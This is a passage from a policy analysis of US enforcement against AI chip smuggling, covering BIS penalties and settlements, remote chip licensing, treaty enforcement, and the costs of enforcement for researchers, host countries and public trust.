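These amounts used to be much lower for less serious cases. Before September 2024, the guidelines capped the base penalty at $125,000 per violation if the company disclosed it and $250,000 if it did not, according to the law firm Freshfields. On a $6 million sale, $250,000 is about 4% of the price, which a company could have treated as a business expense.

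BIS then raises or lowers the base amount. The aggravating factors are wilful or reckless conduct, managers' awareness of the conduct, harm to national security or foreign policy, and a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation. Mitigating factors include prompt corrective action and exceptional cooperation. The company's size, experience, history and quality of compliance programme can raise or lower the amount.

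Another mitigating factor is that BIS would probably have granted a licence if the company had applied. This could matter a great deal for AI chips. Since January 2026 BIS has considered sales of the H200 to China case by case, so an H200 seller that forgot to apply can argue that it might have received a licence, though a seller of Blackwell chips cannot plausibly do so.

Good-faith mistakes often lead only to a closing letter or a warning. For cases that warrant more than a warning but less than a fine, BIS can impose training and compliance duties along with a suspended denial order, which takes effect only if the company breaks the terms.

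### Is it worth confessing?

For the 25 servers, disclosure halves the maximum fine from $6 million to $3 million if the case is not egregious. Considering only the fine, the company would do better to stay silent unless it thought BIS had more than a 50% chance of finding out. But if its silence helped make the case egregious, the maximum would rise to $12 million, and disclosure would be the better choice if the chance of detection were above 25%.

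In practice, the incentive to disclose is stronger, because most companies that come forward are not fined. BIS says it has resolved nearly all past disclosures with no-action or warning letters, according to the law firm Troutman. One exception Troutman cites is the German engineering company Exyte, which reported its own violations and still paid $1.5 million.

Disclosure can also prevent a prosecution. *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) lists the Justice Department's four conditions for declining to prosecute: the company discloses voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem in good time, and there are no aggravating circumstances. A company that tells only BIS generally gets no credit from the Justice Department, so it may need to disclose to both.

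The German manufacturer Bosch was the first to benefit from this policy in an export control case. Two of its subsidiaries had sold Huawei about $72 million worth of sensors and software without licences between 2020 and 2024. Bosch's American export compliance team had only two employees and misunderstood the foreign direct product rule. The company ignored several warnings from other firms. It later reported itself before finishing its own investigation, and it added 66 compliance staff. BIS fined it about $36 million. The Justice Department took $11.4 million in profits, part of which counts towards the fine, and did not prosecute.

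### What companies have paid

The largest recent penalty went to Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment. It sent ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon, to a subsidiary in South Korea for assembly and testing and then on to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The company reasoned that the work in South Korea made the machines foreign products. BIS rejected this reasoning and fined the company $252,500,300, twice the value of the transactions. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* calls such a maximum penalty uncommon. The settlement also included two annual audits and a suspended denial order.

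Cadence Design Systems, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, sold controlled technology to Chinese organisations on the Entity List. BIS imposed a $95 million penalty, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. Cadence also pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over sales to a Chinese military university. The total came to about $140 million after the agencies credited some payments against others.

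At the other end of the scale, KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a California company that sold brushes to two listed Chinese companies through distributors. BIS suspended the company's entire penalty.

| Company | Settlement | Conduct | BIS penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | July 2025 | Sales of chip-design technology to listed organisations | $95 million |
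| Exyte | January 2026 | Transfers within China of over 800 items, worth $2.85 million, for an SMIC factory | $1.5 million |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | 54 shipments of equipment to SMIC through South Korea | $252.5 million |
| Californian manufacturer | April 2026 | 18 sales of brushes, worth $400,088 in total | $1.7 million, suspended |
| Bosch | Mid-2026 | $72 million in sales to Huawei | About $36 million |

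Bosch paid half the value of its sales and Exyte slightly more than half, close to the guidelines' base amount for a less serious case that the company discloses. Applied Materials paid twice the value of its sales. A company that discovers its own violation can therefore estimate its likely fine fairly well. However, none of these cases involved AI accelerators, and BIS could treat selling advanced chips as more harmful than selling smartphone sensors.

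David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, considers the maximum fines too low and compares them with the $1.2 million per violation allowed for military exports. *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025), from Self's office, describes a proposal to raise the civil maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value.

A simple calculation supports some increase in fines. If a smuggler keeps 30% of each sale price as profit, a fine of twice the sale price outweighs the profit only if the chance of paying it exceeds 15%. If the fine is four times the price, the chance need only exceed 7.5%. Neither fine would deter a shell company that has no assets left by the time BIS finds it. Higher fines mainly threaten established companies, many of which would also break fewer rules if someone explained the rules to them. *Trump Administration Ratchets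 Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen.

BIS's enforcement arm more than pays for itself. In fiscal year 2025 it received $87 million in funding and brought in $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, plus more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures, according to Lokmat Times. The claim in the joint statement on Megaspeed that penalties have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration is hard to interpret. It cannot refer to total penalties, because BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, and eighteen times that fine alone would be $5.4 billion.

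### Seizures and criminal charges

Under the 2018 act, each criminal violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant broke the law wilfully. A missing chip is far from enough to prove this, so they usually need messages, payments or witnesses. After a conviction, the Commerce Secretary can deny the person export privileges for up to ten years.

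Officials have relied on criminal cases against AI chip smugglers, including one that began in March 2026 over replica servers. Prosecutors charged 17 people in six investigations between the Trump administration taking office and mid-November 2026, according to the Departments of Commerce and Justice.

Agents can seize chips earlier, on probable cause that somebody is exporting them illegally. Abroad, seizure is up to the local authorities. Malaysia, for example, is investigating whether AI hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary has since left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

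Singapore has gone furthest in bringing charges under its own law. Its investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers that might contain Nvidia chips. Investigators found that servers from Dell and Supermicro had gone to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia. In July 2026, prosecutors charged three Aperia Group companies and a fourth firm, Luxuriate Your Life, with false representation. The seized assets were worth S$56 million, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026).

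In November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that two companies where Shi held senior posts allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. The police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers came from Aperia's fraud. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both. If every server held eight H100s, the servers would contain 7,336 chips with a combined TPP of about 116 million, almost ten times the threshold in the November rule on rentals.

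The legal approach is clever, because the prosecutors need to show that somebody deceived the supplier and that Shi had reason to suspect it. They don't have to prove a breach of American export law or find the servers in China. But it is still slow. The first three defendants went to court in February 2025, almost 21 months before Shi did.

A single house accounts for most of the S$56 million. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reports that the police prohibited its disposal and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. A ban on disposal keeps an asset available to the court, leaves it with its owner, and is easy to lift. Officials could treat disputed servers the same way, letting an operator keep using them but not move or sell them.

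### What sellers can do themselves

A seller can stop supplying a customer without a government's permission, and on a suspicion that would not satisfy a court. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list within about a month of the request for records. A customer that thinks this is unfair can complain to the seller or sue for breach of contract, but it has no general right to buy chips.

Such a list is private, and sellers who jointly agreed to boycott a customer could violate competition law. It is better for the first seller to tell BIS, which can then warn the others with red flag letters. A seller that delivers after such a warning can no longer claim it did not know.

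Sellers can also withdraw support by refusing repairs, replacement parts and software updates. This affects chips already delivered, but only gradually, because a working H100 keeps running after its warranty ends and independent shops can repair some faults. Withdrawing security updates is riskier because it also exposes the operator's innocent customers to attacks. Refusing spare parts is usually the better first step. The seller can also ask for a failed chip's serial number before sending a replacement.

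### Switching chips off from afar

None of these measures stops a smuggled chip from working once it has reached a data centre in China. Remote disabling would, but it remains a proposal. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them.

An expiring licence is harder to evade than a kill switch that waits for a shutdown command, because a smuggler would block the command with a firewall. The chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid digital licence, signed by an authority and tied to its serial number. If the authority stopped renewing the licence, the chip would slow down or stop, even without an internet connection.

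For this to work, each chip would need a secure processor to check the licence, a clock or usage counter that the owner could not reset, and protection against old firmware that skips the check. The H100's protection may be too weak, so the scheme would not work on most of the millions of chips already in use, and smugglers might pay extra for them. Congress would probably also have to legislate, since existing measures control transactions and do not clearly let BIS shut down a lawfully bought machine.

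The case for expiring licences is that they would work where American inspectors cannot go. They would also make smuggling less profitable, because few buyers would pay $30,000 for a chip that might stop working in three months. Under a treaty, they could enforce a limit on training without anyone entering a rival's data centre.

The main practical objection to licensing is that it could disable chips by mistake. Suppose each chip has a 0.01% chance of failing to renew its licence in a given month. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A large training run can survive that, since Meta's run of 16,384 GPUs had nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day. A fault at the licensing authority would be far worse because it could affect every chip due for renewal. A grace period of several weeks would give engineers time to fix the fault,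 but it would also let smuggled chips run for longer.

Officials could also withdraw a licence from an honest owner. In the earlier example, the operator whose explanation about repairs did not hold up still had a 23% chance of being honest. That is a high risk of error for a measure that could stop all of the operator's customers' work overnight. Slowing the chips would do less damage than stopping them and would still give the owner a strong reason to let inspectors in.

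Abuse is harder to prevent. A government could threaten to switch off an ally's data centres during a trade dispute, and a hacker who stole the signing key could issue licences to smugglers or cut off honest owners. Splitting the key among five organisations, any three of which could sign together, would make both kinds of abuse harder. Foreign buyers might still prefer Chinese chips to American ones that Washington can influence after the sale, so even a well-designed system could weaken export controls in the long run. It seems wiser to try reversible limits on a few high-risk shipments before requiring them on every chip.

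### Enforcement between states

A treaty on AI training would need a different set of responses, because courts cannot imprison a government. The obvious first step is for one government to ask another to explain a gap in its chip register. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a possible model, gives a state up to ten days to answer a request for an explanation. That might be too slow for AI, since 1,000 H100s could reach the draft superintelligence treaty's training limit in 12 days. The government should therefore have to pause the chips in question while it prepares its answer.

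If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors could visit the site under the draft's provision for challenge inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar right of inspection, but no state used it in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments apparently thought it too risky to make the accusation on incomplete evidence. Allowing a fixed number of inspections a year without a stated reason might make requests less hostile.

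The next response is to suspend the supply of chips. The draft's coalition would apply export controls to AI chips and to the materials and equipment for making them. The International Atomic Energy Agency can similarly suspend nuclear assistance to a country that breaks its safeguards and ask for equipment back. Suspension would be a serious threat to most countries because they cannot make advanced chips. It would take longer to hurt a country with a large stock of chips, and governments would need to act before that stock was big enough for a dangerous project.

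Beyond that, Scher and colleagues propose the usual forms of international pressure, such as economic sanctions and visa bans, and would have the coalition disrupt the development of superintelligence "if needed". Between states, disruption could range from cutting a data centre's power supply to a cyberattack or a military strike. They defend such strong enforcement by arguing that even a 10% risk of human extinction is unacceptable. A reader who thinks the risk is much smaller will consider war the greater danger. Even those who share their estimate should want far better evidence than an inventory difference before anyone attacks a data centre, since bad records cause most such differences and nobody can reverse a strike.

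The measures would also work much better against smaller countries than against the coalition's leaders, the United States and China, which would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. If either cheated, the other could publish its evidence, impose sanctions or resume its own AI development, but no higher authority could order the offender to stop. The draft therefore supports independent checks by both countries, so that either could discover a violation early enough to respond.

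## What enforcement costs research and public trust

Most measures against a chip operator also affect people who had no part in the suspected breach. A cloud company's customers may have customers of their own, and all of them depend on the company's landlord, lenders and supply of spare parts. Officials need many of the same people to report unusual orders and let inspectors in, so harming them can make later enforcement harder.

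### How a blacklisting spreads

The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Within a day, Malaysia's government advised data centres not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The advice goes further than the listing, which restricts supplying the companies with goods, software and technology under US export rules but does not stop anyone renting them floor space.

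DayOne, one of Megaspeed's landlords, began contacting its lenders the same day. *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that DayOne will end its contracts with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, within 90 days. Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts from DayOne, enough to power 150 racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs each, not counting cooling. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at another data centre in Johor, owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Alibaba sells cloud services itself, so some of the people who lose access to computing may never have heard of Speedmatrix.

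An eviction can also make chips harder to track. Speedmatrix may have to move thousands of GPUs by about the end of February 2027, and chips are easiest to lose in transit. Inspectors should record the serial numbers before the GPUs leave the building.

A customer's loss depends mostly on how much warning it gets. Developers regularly save the state of a training run in a checkpoint, a file from which they can resume. Suppose a university group rents 64 H100s for six weeks at $2.50 per chip-hour, which costs about $161,000. If the host shuts down without warning after four weeks and the group has no checkpoint saved elsewhere, it loses about $107,000 worth of computing. With a day's notice, it would lose almost nothing. A checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters is about one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in 13 minutes, though 100 terabytes of training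 data would take 22 hours.

The group then has to find 64 free GPUs elsewhere, which can take weeks when chips are scarce. A company can usually wait that long, but a doctoral student whose funding ends in June may not be able to.

Closing a whole site over a small number of missing chips is disproportionately costly. The invented Malaysian company could not account for 200 chips, but 18,900 were in its racks. If those 18,900 are H100s, all rented out at $2.50 an hour each, a one-month closure would lose about $34 million in rentals. The 200 missing chips cost $8 million at most.

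There appears to be no public count of the training runs or research projects that enforcement has interrupted. Cloud companies know when they cut off a customer but have little reason to publish those cases.

### Cut off by employer or passport

Researchers can also lose their tools because of where they work. In June 2020, two Chinese universities, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University, lost access to MATLAB, a widely used American program for mathematical computing, after the US put them on the Entity List. The US listed them because they do military research, but undergraduates who used MATLAB for coursework lost it too.

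Companies often do more than the law requires, because a violation could cost them far more than losing a customer. Two weeks after Huawei went on the Entity List in May 2019, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. The Commerce Department soon clarified, at almost no cost to the government, that the rules allowed peer review, and the institute dropped the ban within days of imposing it.

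The November 2026 rule could cause similar mistakes. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest. The rental threshold concerns companies, so a Chinese doctoral student at a Malaysian university is apparently not a restricted customer. A cautious cloud company may still turn the student away, since checking passports is much cheaper than tracing who owns a company. BIS could prevent some of these mistakes by publishing worked examples that cover universities.

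In the United States, giving a foreign national controlled technology or source code counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country and may need a licence. In a July 2026 survey of 31 companies by the US-China Business Council, a business lobby, only about 20 answered the question on these licences, and 35% of those, or roughly seven, complained of delays. Some said they had trouble recruiting foreign nationals or staffing research projects (Zheng, 2026, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*).

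### What happened to Chinese-American scientists

The best evidence of how security enforcement affects researchers comes from outside the chip trade. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage under which it also prosecuted academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese funding. One of them was Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prosecutors dropped all charges against him in January 2022, a year after his arrest, and the department ended the programme the following month.

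*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) reports a survey, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022, of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. The study also tracked careers through the addresses on scientific papers and found that a growing number of Chinese-descent scientists were leaving the United States for China.

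Frightened scientists were probably more likely to answer the survey, and nobody had asked the same questions before 2018. Scientists had also begun moving back to China years earlier, as Chinese universities grew richer. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Ruixue Jia and colleagues, 2024) provides a better comparison. It covers life scientists during investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. After the investigations began, the output of scientists who had worked with colleagues in China fell relative to that of scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. Most of those who had worked with colleagues in China were never investigated themselves.

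These studies are evidence by analogy, and the analogy is imperfect. A scientist who fears prison has more reason to change their behaviour than one who fears losing a cloud account, and chip enforcement mostly targets companies. But the studies make it plausible that people will avoid lawful work if they cannot tell what will attract an investigator's attention. For AI research, that could mean dropping a Chinese co-author or not applying for time on a shared cluster. Nobody seems to have measured whether compute controls have this effect.

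### Waiting for a licence

Delays are easier to measure, although the available figures cover different groups.

| Source of the figure | Applications covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's annual reports, as Zheng relays them | Export licences in 2023 | 38 days on average |
| The same reports | Export licences in 2025 | 62 days on average |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Members' chip exports to allies in the first half of 2025 | 76 days on average |
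| CSIS survey, January to March 2026 | 31 technology exporters | 56% report an average above 180 days |
| US-China Business Council survey, July 2026 | 31 companies | 66% have had a licence pending for at least three months |

Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports the industry association's figure, which covers exports to countries such as Canada, Japan and the UK, so suspicion of the destination cannot explain all of the delay.

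The survey answers show much longer waits than the official average. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a third of respondents reported average waits of more than 300 days, and only 22% said their average was within the 90 days that the rules allow. About two-thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and China was a main market for 77% of them, so their applications were harder than most. Exporters with China as a main market reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the rest, though only seven companies were in the second group. CSIS acknowledges that companies with a grievance were also more likely to respond. The official average may understate waits if BIS counts only finished applications, because it would leave out those still pending after a year.

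Despite these reservations, licensing has clearly slowed. The official average processing time rose by about 63% in two years, while the number of applications BIS processed fell by nearly 20%. In a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July, lawmakers blamed the loss of roughly 20% of the Commerce Department's staff. Earlier staffing growth had not solved the problem either. Funded positions at BIS rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that the bureau had never assessed how many people it would need in the long term.

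Neither survey covered universities, which usually have less legal help than a chip company. Several companies in the CSIS survey had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application, which a university laboratory that needs two servers is unlikely to do. A 180-day wait takes up a sixth of a three-year research grant, and any equipment already in a warehouse loses value during that time.

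### Southeast Asia and Brazil since the November rule

The new licence requirement for five countries adds applications to this queue. It has been in force for less than a month, so most of the evidence about its effects comes from forecasts and interviews.

Malaysia has a lot of investment at stake. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports nearly US$100 billion of investment in the country's data centres since 2021. Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that capital had "become more selective" rather than fled, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. Another of Mustaffa's sources, a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre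 project, thought up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

That last estimate deserves little weight. It comes from one anonymous person, who also said that operators sign up for more electricity than they need in order to lock in the price. Some of the cancelled capacity would therefore never have existed anyway.

Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, made a more systematic estimate from known owners and tenants. About 32% of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, and the share could be as high as 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. The range is wide because there are no public data on how much of this capacity serves Chinese companies. Local banks are also exposed because they made 31% of the region's known syndicated data-centre loans, more than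 European or Chinese banks did.

None of this shows what will happen to researchers. If Chinese tenants leave, their landlords will need new customers and may rent out GPUs at lower prices, which would help a university in Kuala Lumpur. If lenders instead cancel the next data centre, GPUs will become scarcer. Garcia Herrero suggests watching rental prices, Malaysia's server imports and cancelled leases over the coming months. Rental prices are the most useful for judging the effect on research because laboratories pay them directly.

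In Brazil, the rule could delay an AI supercomputer planned by the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC), a public institution. The laboratory plans to spend about R$1 billion on the machine, which may need thousands of accelerators. Queiroz (2026) points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the purchase could need American licences, depending on which processors the laboratory selects. The rule doesn't mention or suspend the project. It also doesn't distinguish between public laboratories and private companies, though it would exempt an American cloud company building in Brazil.

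### Protecting bystanders

Regulators can avoid much of this harm, but every safeguard also helps smugglers in some way. The table applies four safeguards to H100s and to the hypothetical Malaysian site, which has 18,900 chips remaining.

| Safeguard | Who benefits | What it costs in enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt anyone with 64 chips or fewer | Most single research groups | 12 front companies could together exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
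| Let the site keep running under monitoring | Customers whose chips are still there | About 300 checks, or 25 hours' work, for a 95% chance of noticing that another 1% of the chips have gone |
| Allow 90 days to move work elsewhere | Projects already under way | 760 H100s could finish five training runs at the draft superintelligence treaty's limit |
| Decide appeals within three weeks | Operators under mistaken suspicion | Officials have to prepare their evidence sooner and may have to reveal some of it |

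An exemption for small holders is the simplest of these because officials don't have to decide individual cases. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption was generous, letting a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The purpose of the exemption should determine its size. A limit of eight chips would force smugglers to use 95 front companies instead of 12, but it would also exclude many university clusters. Exempting accredited universities up to 64 chips, and everyone else up to eight, would help research without making front companies much more useful, though officials would have to decide who counts as a university.

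Continued operation works best if officials let computing go on at the site but stop chips from leaving it. They could also temporarily halt deliveries of spare parts, because at a failure rate of 5% a year, three months without replacements would idle only about 240 of the 18,900 chips, which most customers would barely notice. However, if officials suspect that the operator is renting remote access to companies the law excludes, keeping the site running would let the suspected offence continue, and they would need to see the rental logs or suspend the suspected accounts.

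The 90 days in the table match the time the November rule gives existing data centres. A week would be enough for a university that only needs to copy its files. The remaining time is useful for finding other chips, so officials could grant a week automatically and more time to customers who show they are looking. A customer that is itself under suspicion should get less time, since it could use it to finish a forbidden run.

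Companies can appeal some measures quickly. If a company appeals a temporary denial order, an administrative law judge has 10 working days to recommend a decision and the head of BIS has another five to make it. The Entity List has no comparable process in practice. The case of Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, shows the value of an outside judge. In January 2021 the US Defense Department put it on a list that would have barred Americans from investing in it, saying it had military ties. Eight weeks later a federal judge found the evidence weak and suspended the measure, and in May the department removed the company from the list. Because the law shields Entity List decisions from most judicial review, a chip company with an equally good case might have no outside judge to hear it.

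### What the public thinks

Americans tell pollsters that they want more regulation of AI but doubt the government can provide it. The Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, of 5,410 adults surveyed in August 2024, 58% were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that 80% of Americans would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

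These answers suggest that regulators have public permission to act but could lose it through incompetence. They are very limited evidence of what people think about chips, because pollsters asked about AI rules in general, before the Megaspeed scandal, and most people probably think of chatbots. Pollsters would learn more by describing a location check, or the closure of a data centre over missing chips, and asking what evidence people would want officials to have first.

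### Do companies respond to fair treatment?

Psychologists and criminologists who study procedural fairness have found that people judge an authority partly by how it treats them, whatever it decides. People are more likely to accept an unwelcome decision if they could give their side and the authority applied the same rules to everyone, was respectful, and explained its reasons.

*Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, made the idea influential. His team interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, and 804 of them again a year later. People who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, and this belief predicted their answers better than fear of punishment did. Those who felt the police or courts had treated them fairly were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate.

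Tyler relied on interviews in which people described their own behaviour, and such studies cannot easily separate cause from effect. Experiments have given mixed results. In Australia, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) had police use a script based on fair treatment at randomly chosen roadside breath tests, which improved drivers' opinion of the police. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford (2015) tried something similar in Scotland, drivers' trust in the officers fell. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in their research review, *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), that fair treatment and obedience often occur together, but that nobody had convincingly shown that one causes the other.

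Some evidence on businesses comes from *Trust and Compliance* (1994), John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai's study of Australian nursing homes. Homes did better at the next inspection when their managers felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. But a nursing home is small, and the manager who meets the inspector can usually fix the problem. At a large chip company, decisions pass through lawyers, sales staff and a board, so a polite inspector has less influence on the result.

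The theory also assumes that people see the authority as their own. A Malaysian cloud company may obey American export rules because it needs Nvidia's chips, without ever accepting that Washington has a right to regulate it. Fair procedures might make such a company more cooperative, but they are unlikely to give it a sense of duty. They will not change the behavior of a shell company that smugglers set up to break the law. Fair procedures are most likely to help with established distributors and cloud companies, because BIS needs their voluntary reports and they can choose how much to disclose.

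Those companies do complain about procedure. In Zheng's survey, only 30% thought BIS followed its established procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, while 47% said so of other export control agencies. Half said their main procedural problem was the lack of meetings of BIS's technical advisory committees, through which industry used to comment on rules. In the CSIS survey, 71% cited a lack of transparency and 8% called BIS "very responsive" to inquiries.

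It is hard to know how much of this criticism is about fairness, since a company that has lost a sale has reason to criticise the agency anyway. But several remedies would take few resources. BIS could tell an applicant that its case is on hold for policy reasons, or publish average waiting times every quarter, as CSIS recommends. It could also reply publicly to the comments on its interim final rules, including those it rejects.

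### The governments that have to cooperate

American officials depend on host governments for access to warehouses in Johor or Jakarta, and the November rule strained those governments' trust. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) quotes the Singapore government's reply that it takes its international reputation seriously. Experts in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) also see a risk to the region's reputation.

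Singapore took its first three chip-fraud defendants to court 21 months before the United States listed it as a country with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. From Washington's side this is consistent, because the risk depends on how many chips pass through a country as well as on how hard its police work. But the Indonesian or Thai government may conclude that cooperating brings little benefit. A published test for leaving the list, such as two years of prompt access for inspectors, would give such governments a reason to keep cooperating.

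Brazil complains that nobody has told it why the AI chip rule covers it. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule groups Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs without explanation. Queiroz adds that the rule names no Brazilian company and gives no evidence of diversion in Brazil. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) makes the same point about all five countries.

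The most likely reason for requiring licences for all of Brazil is a data centre in the state of Ceará for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Souza's *Data center no Brasil* uses this project to explain American interest in who uses Brazilian chips and for what. If the data centre is the reason, the requirement looks too broad. The other half of the rule already covers rentals to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, except for commercial recommender systems, and it would not affect the LNCC's supercomputer. The United States may have classified evidence of smuggling through Brazil. If so, it could share a summary with the Brazilian government.

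Foreign voters are also sceptical of American regulation of AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, including Brazil and Indonesia, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. The question was about AI regulation rather than chips, but the answers suggest that a foreign politician would lose few votes by resisting American inspectors.

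### Chip buyers and the fear of back doors

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a back door, meaning a way into the chip that is hidden from its owner. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

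Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025). He argued that any deliberate weakness would eventually help hackers, and cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws in it, and few people bought it.

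China published no evidence of a back door in the H20. It also had a commercial motive for the complaint, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and in the following weeks officials pressed them to avoid the H20. But the complaint referred to a real American bill, the Chip Security Act, which gave Beijing an argument against Nvidia while it was still only a proposal.

A location check is much less intrusive than a back door, but buyers have reason to ask how far the checks will go. In the Dataquest column *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, objects that a version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". These could reveal what customers do with their chips. Flynn predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their own products as tracking-free. He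 would rather give BIS more money and staff, which would spare his association's members the cost of a tracking system.

Nvidia's position has become harder to explain. When Fleet Intelligence was still optional, the company said it would publish the code for the part that runs on customers' machines. This answers many of the fears, because buyers can check what the software sends. The easier answer was that anyone who felt uneasy could leave the tool out, but Nvidia can't say that to foreign cloud companies now that the tool is compulsory for them. The hidden trackers that American authorities reportedly put in some chip shipments have probably added to the distrust.

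Whether distrust reduces sales depends on what alternatives customers have. Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance in 2013. *How Much Will PRISM Cost the US Cloud Computing Industry?*, by Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, then forecast that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion in sales over three years. They may have lost some customers, but few competitors could offer the same service, and the revenue of Amazon's cloud business roughly quadrupled between 2013 and 2016.

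Nvidia is in a similar position for now. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading Chinese accelerators, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55% to 75% below the four-year-old H100. Chinese buyers also kept paying black-market prices for Nvidia's chips after their own regulator warned about them. Fear of back doors therefore seems to have little influence on companies that badly need computing power. It may matter more to governments buying for sensitive uses, and it will matter more to everyone if Chinese chips catch up. No public study has yet separated the effect of such fears on chip sales from those of price, performance and political pressure.

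### Too harsh or too lax

Enforcement can lose trust by missing violators or by flagging honest companies. In the earlier example of 1,000 operators, the regulator flagged 114 that could not explain a large gap, and 98 of them were honest. If officials published that list, lenders and landlords would probably react as DayOne did, and the honest companies would learn that admitting a gap is dangerous. Private firms can do the same damage. Some of the Asian customers that Nvidia dropped from its approved list after the Taiwan indictments presumably did nothing wrong.

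Tolerated violations do a different kind of harm. A distributor that turns down a suspicious order loses money, and if a competitor fills the order without penalty, the distributor will be less careful next time. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) describes a simple version of this effect. Students could put money into a common pot or keep it while others contributed. Contributions fell over ten rounds when players could not punish those who kept their money, and recovered when they could. Chip sellers work under different conditions from students in a laboratory, but they can also see when competitors break the rules without being punished.

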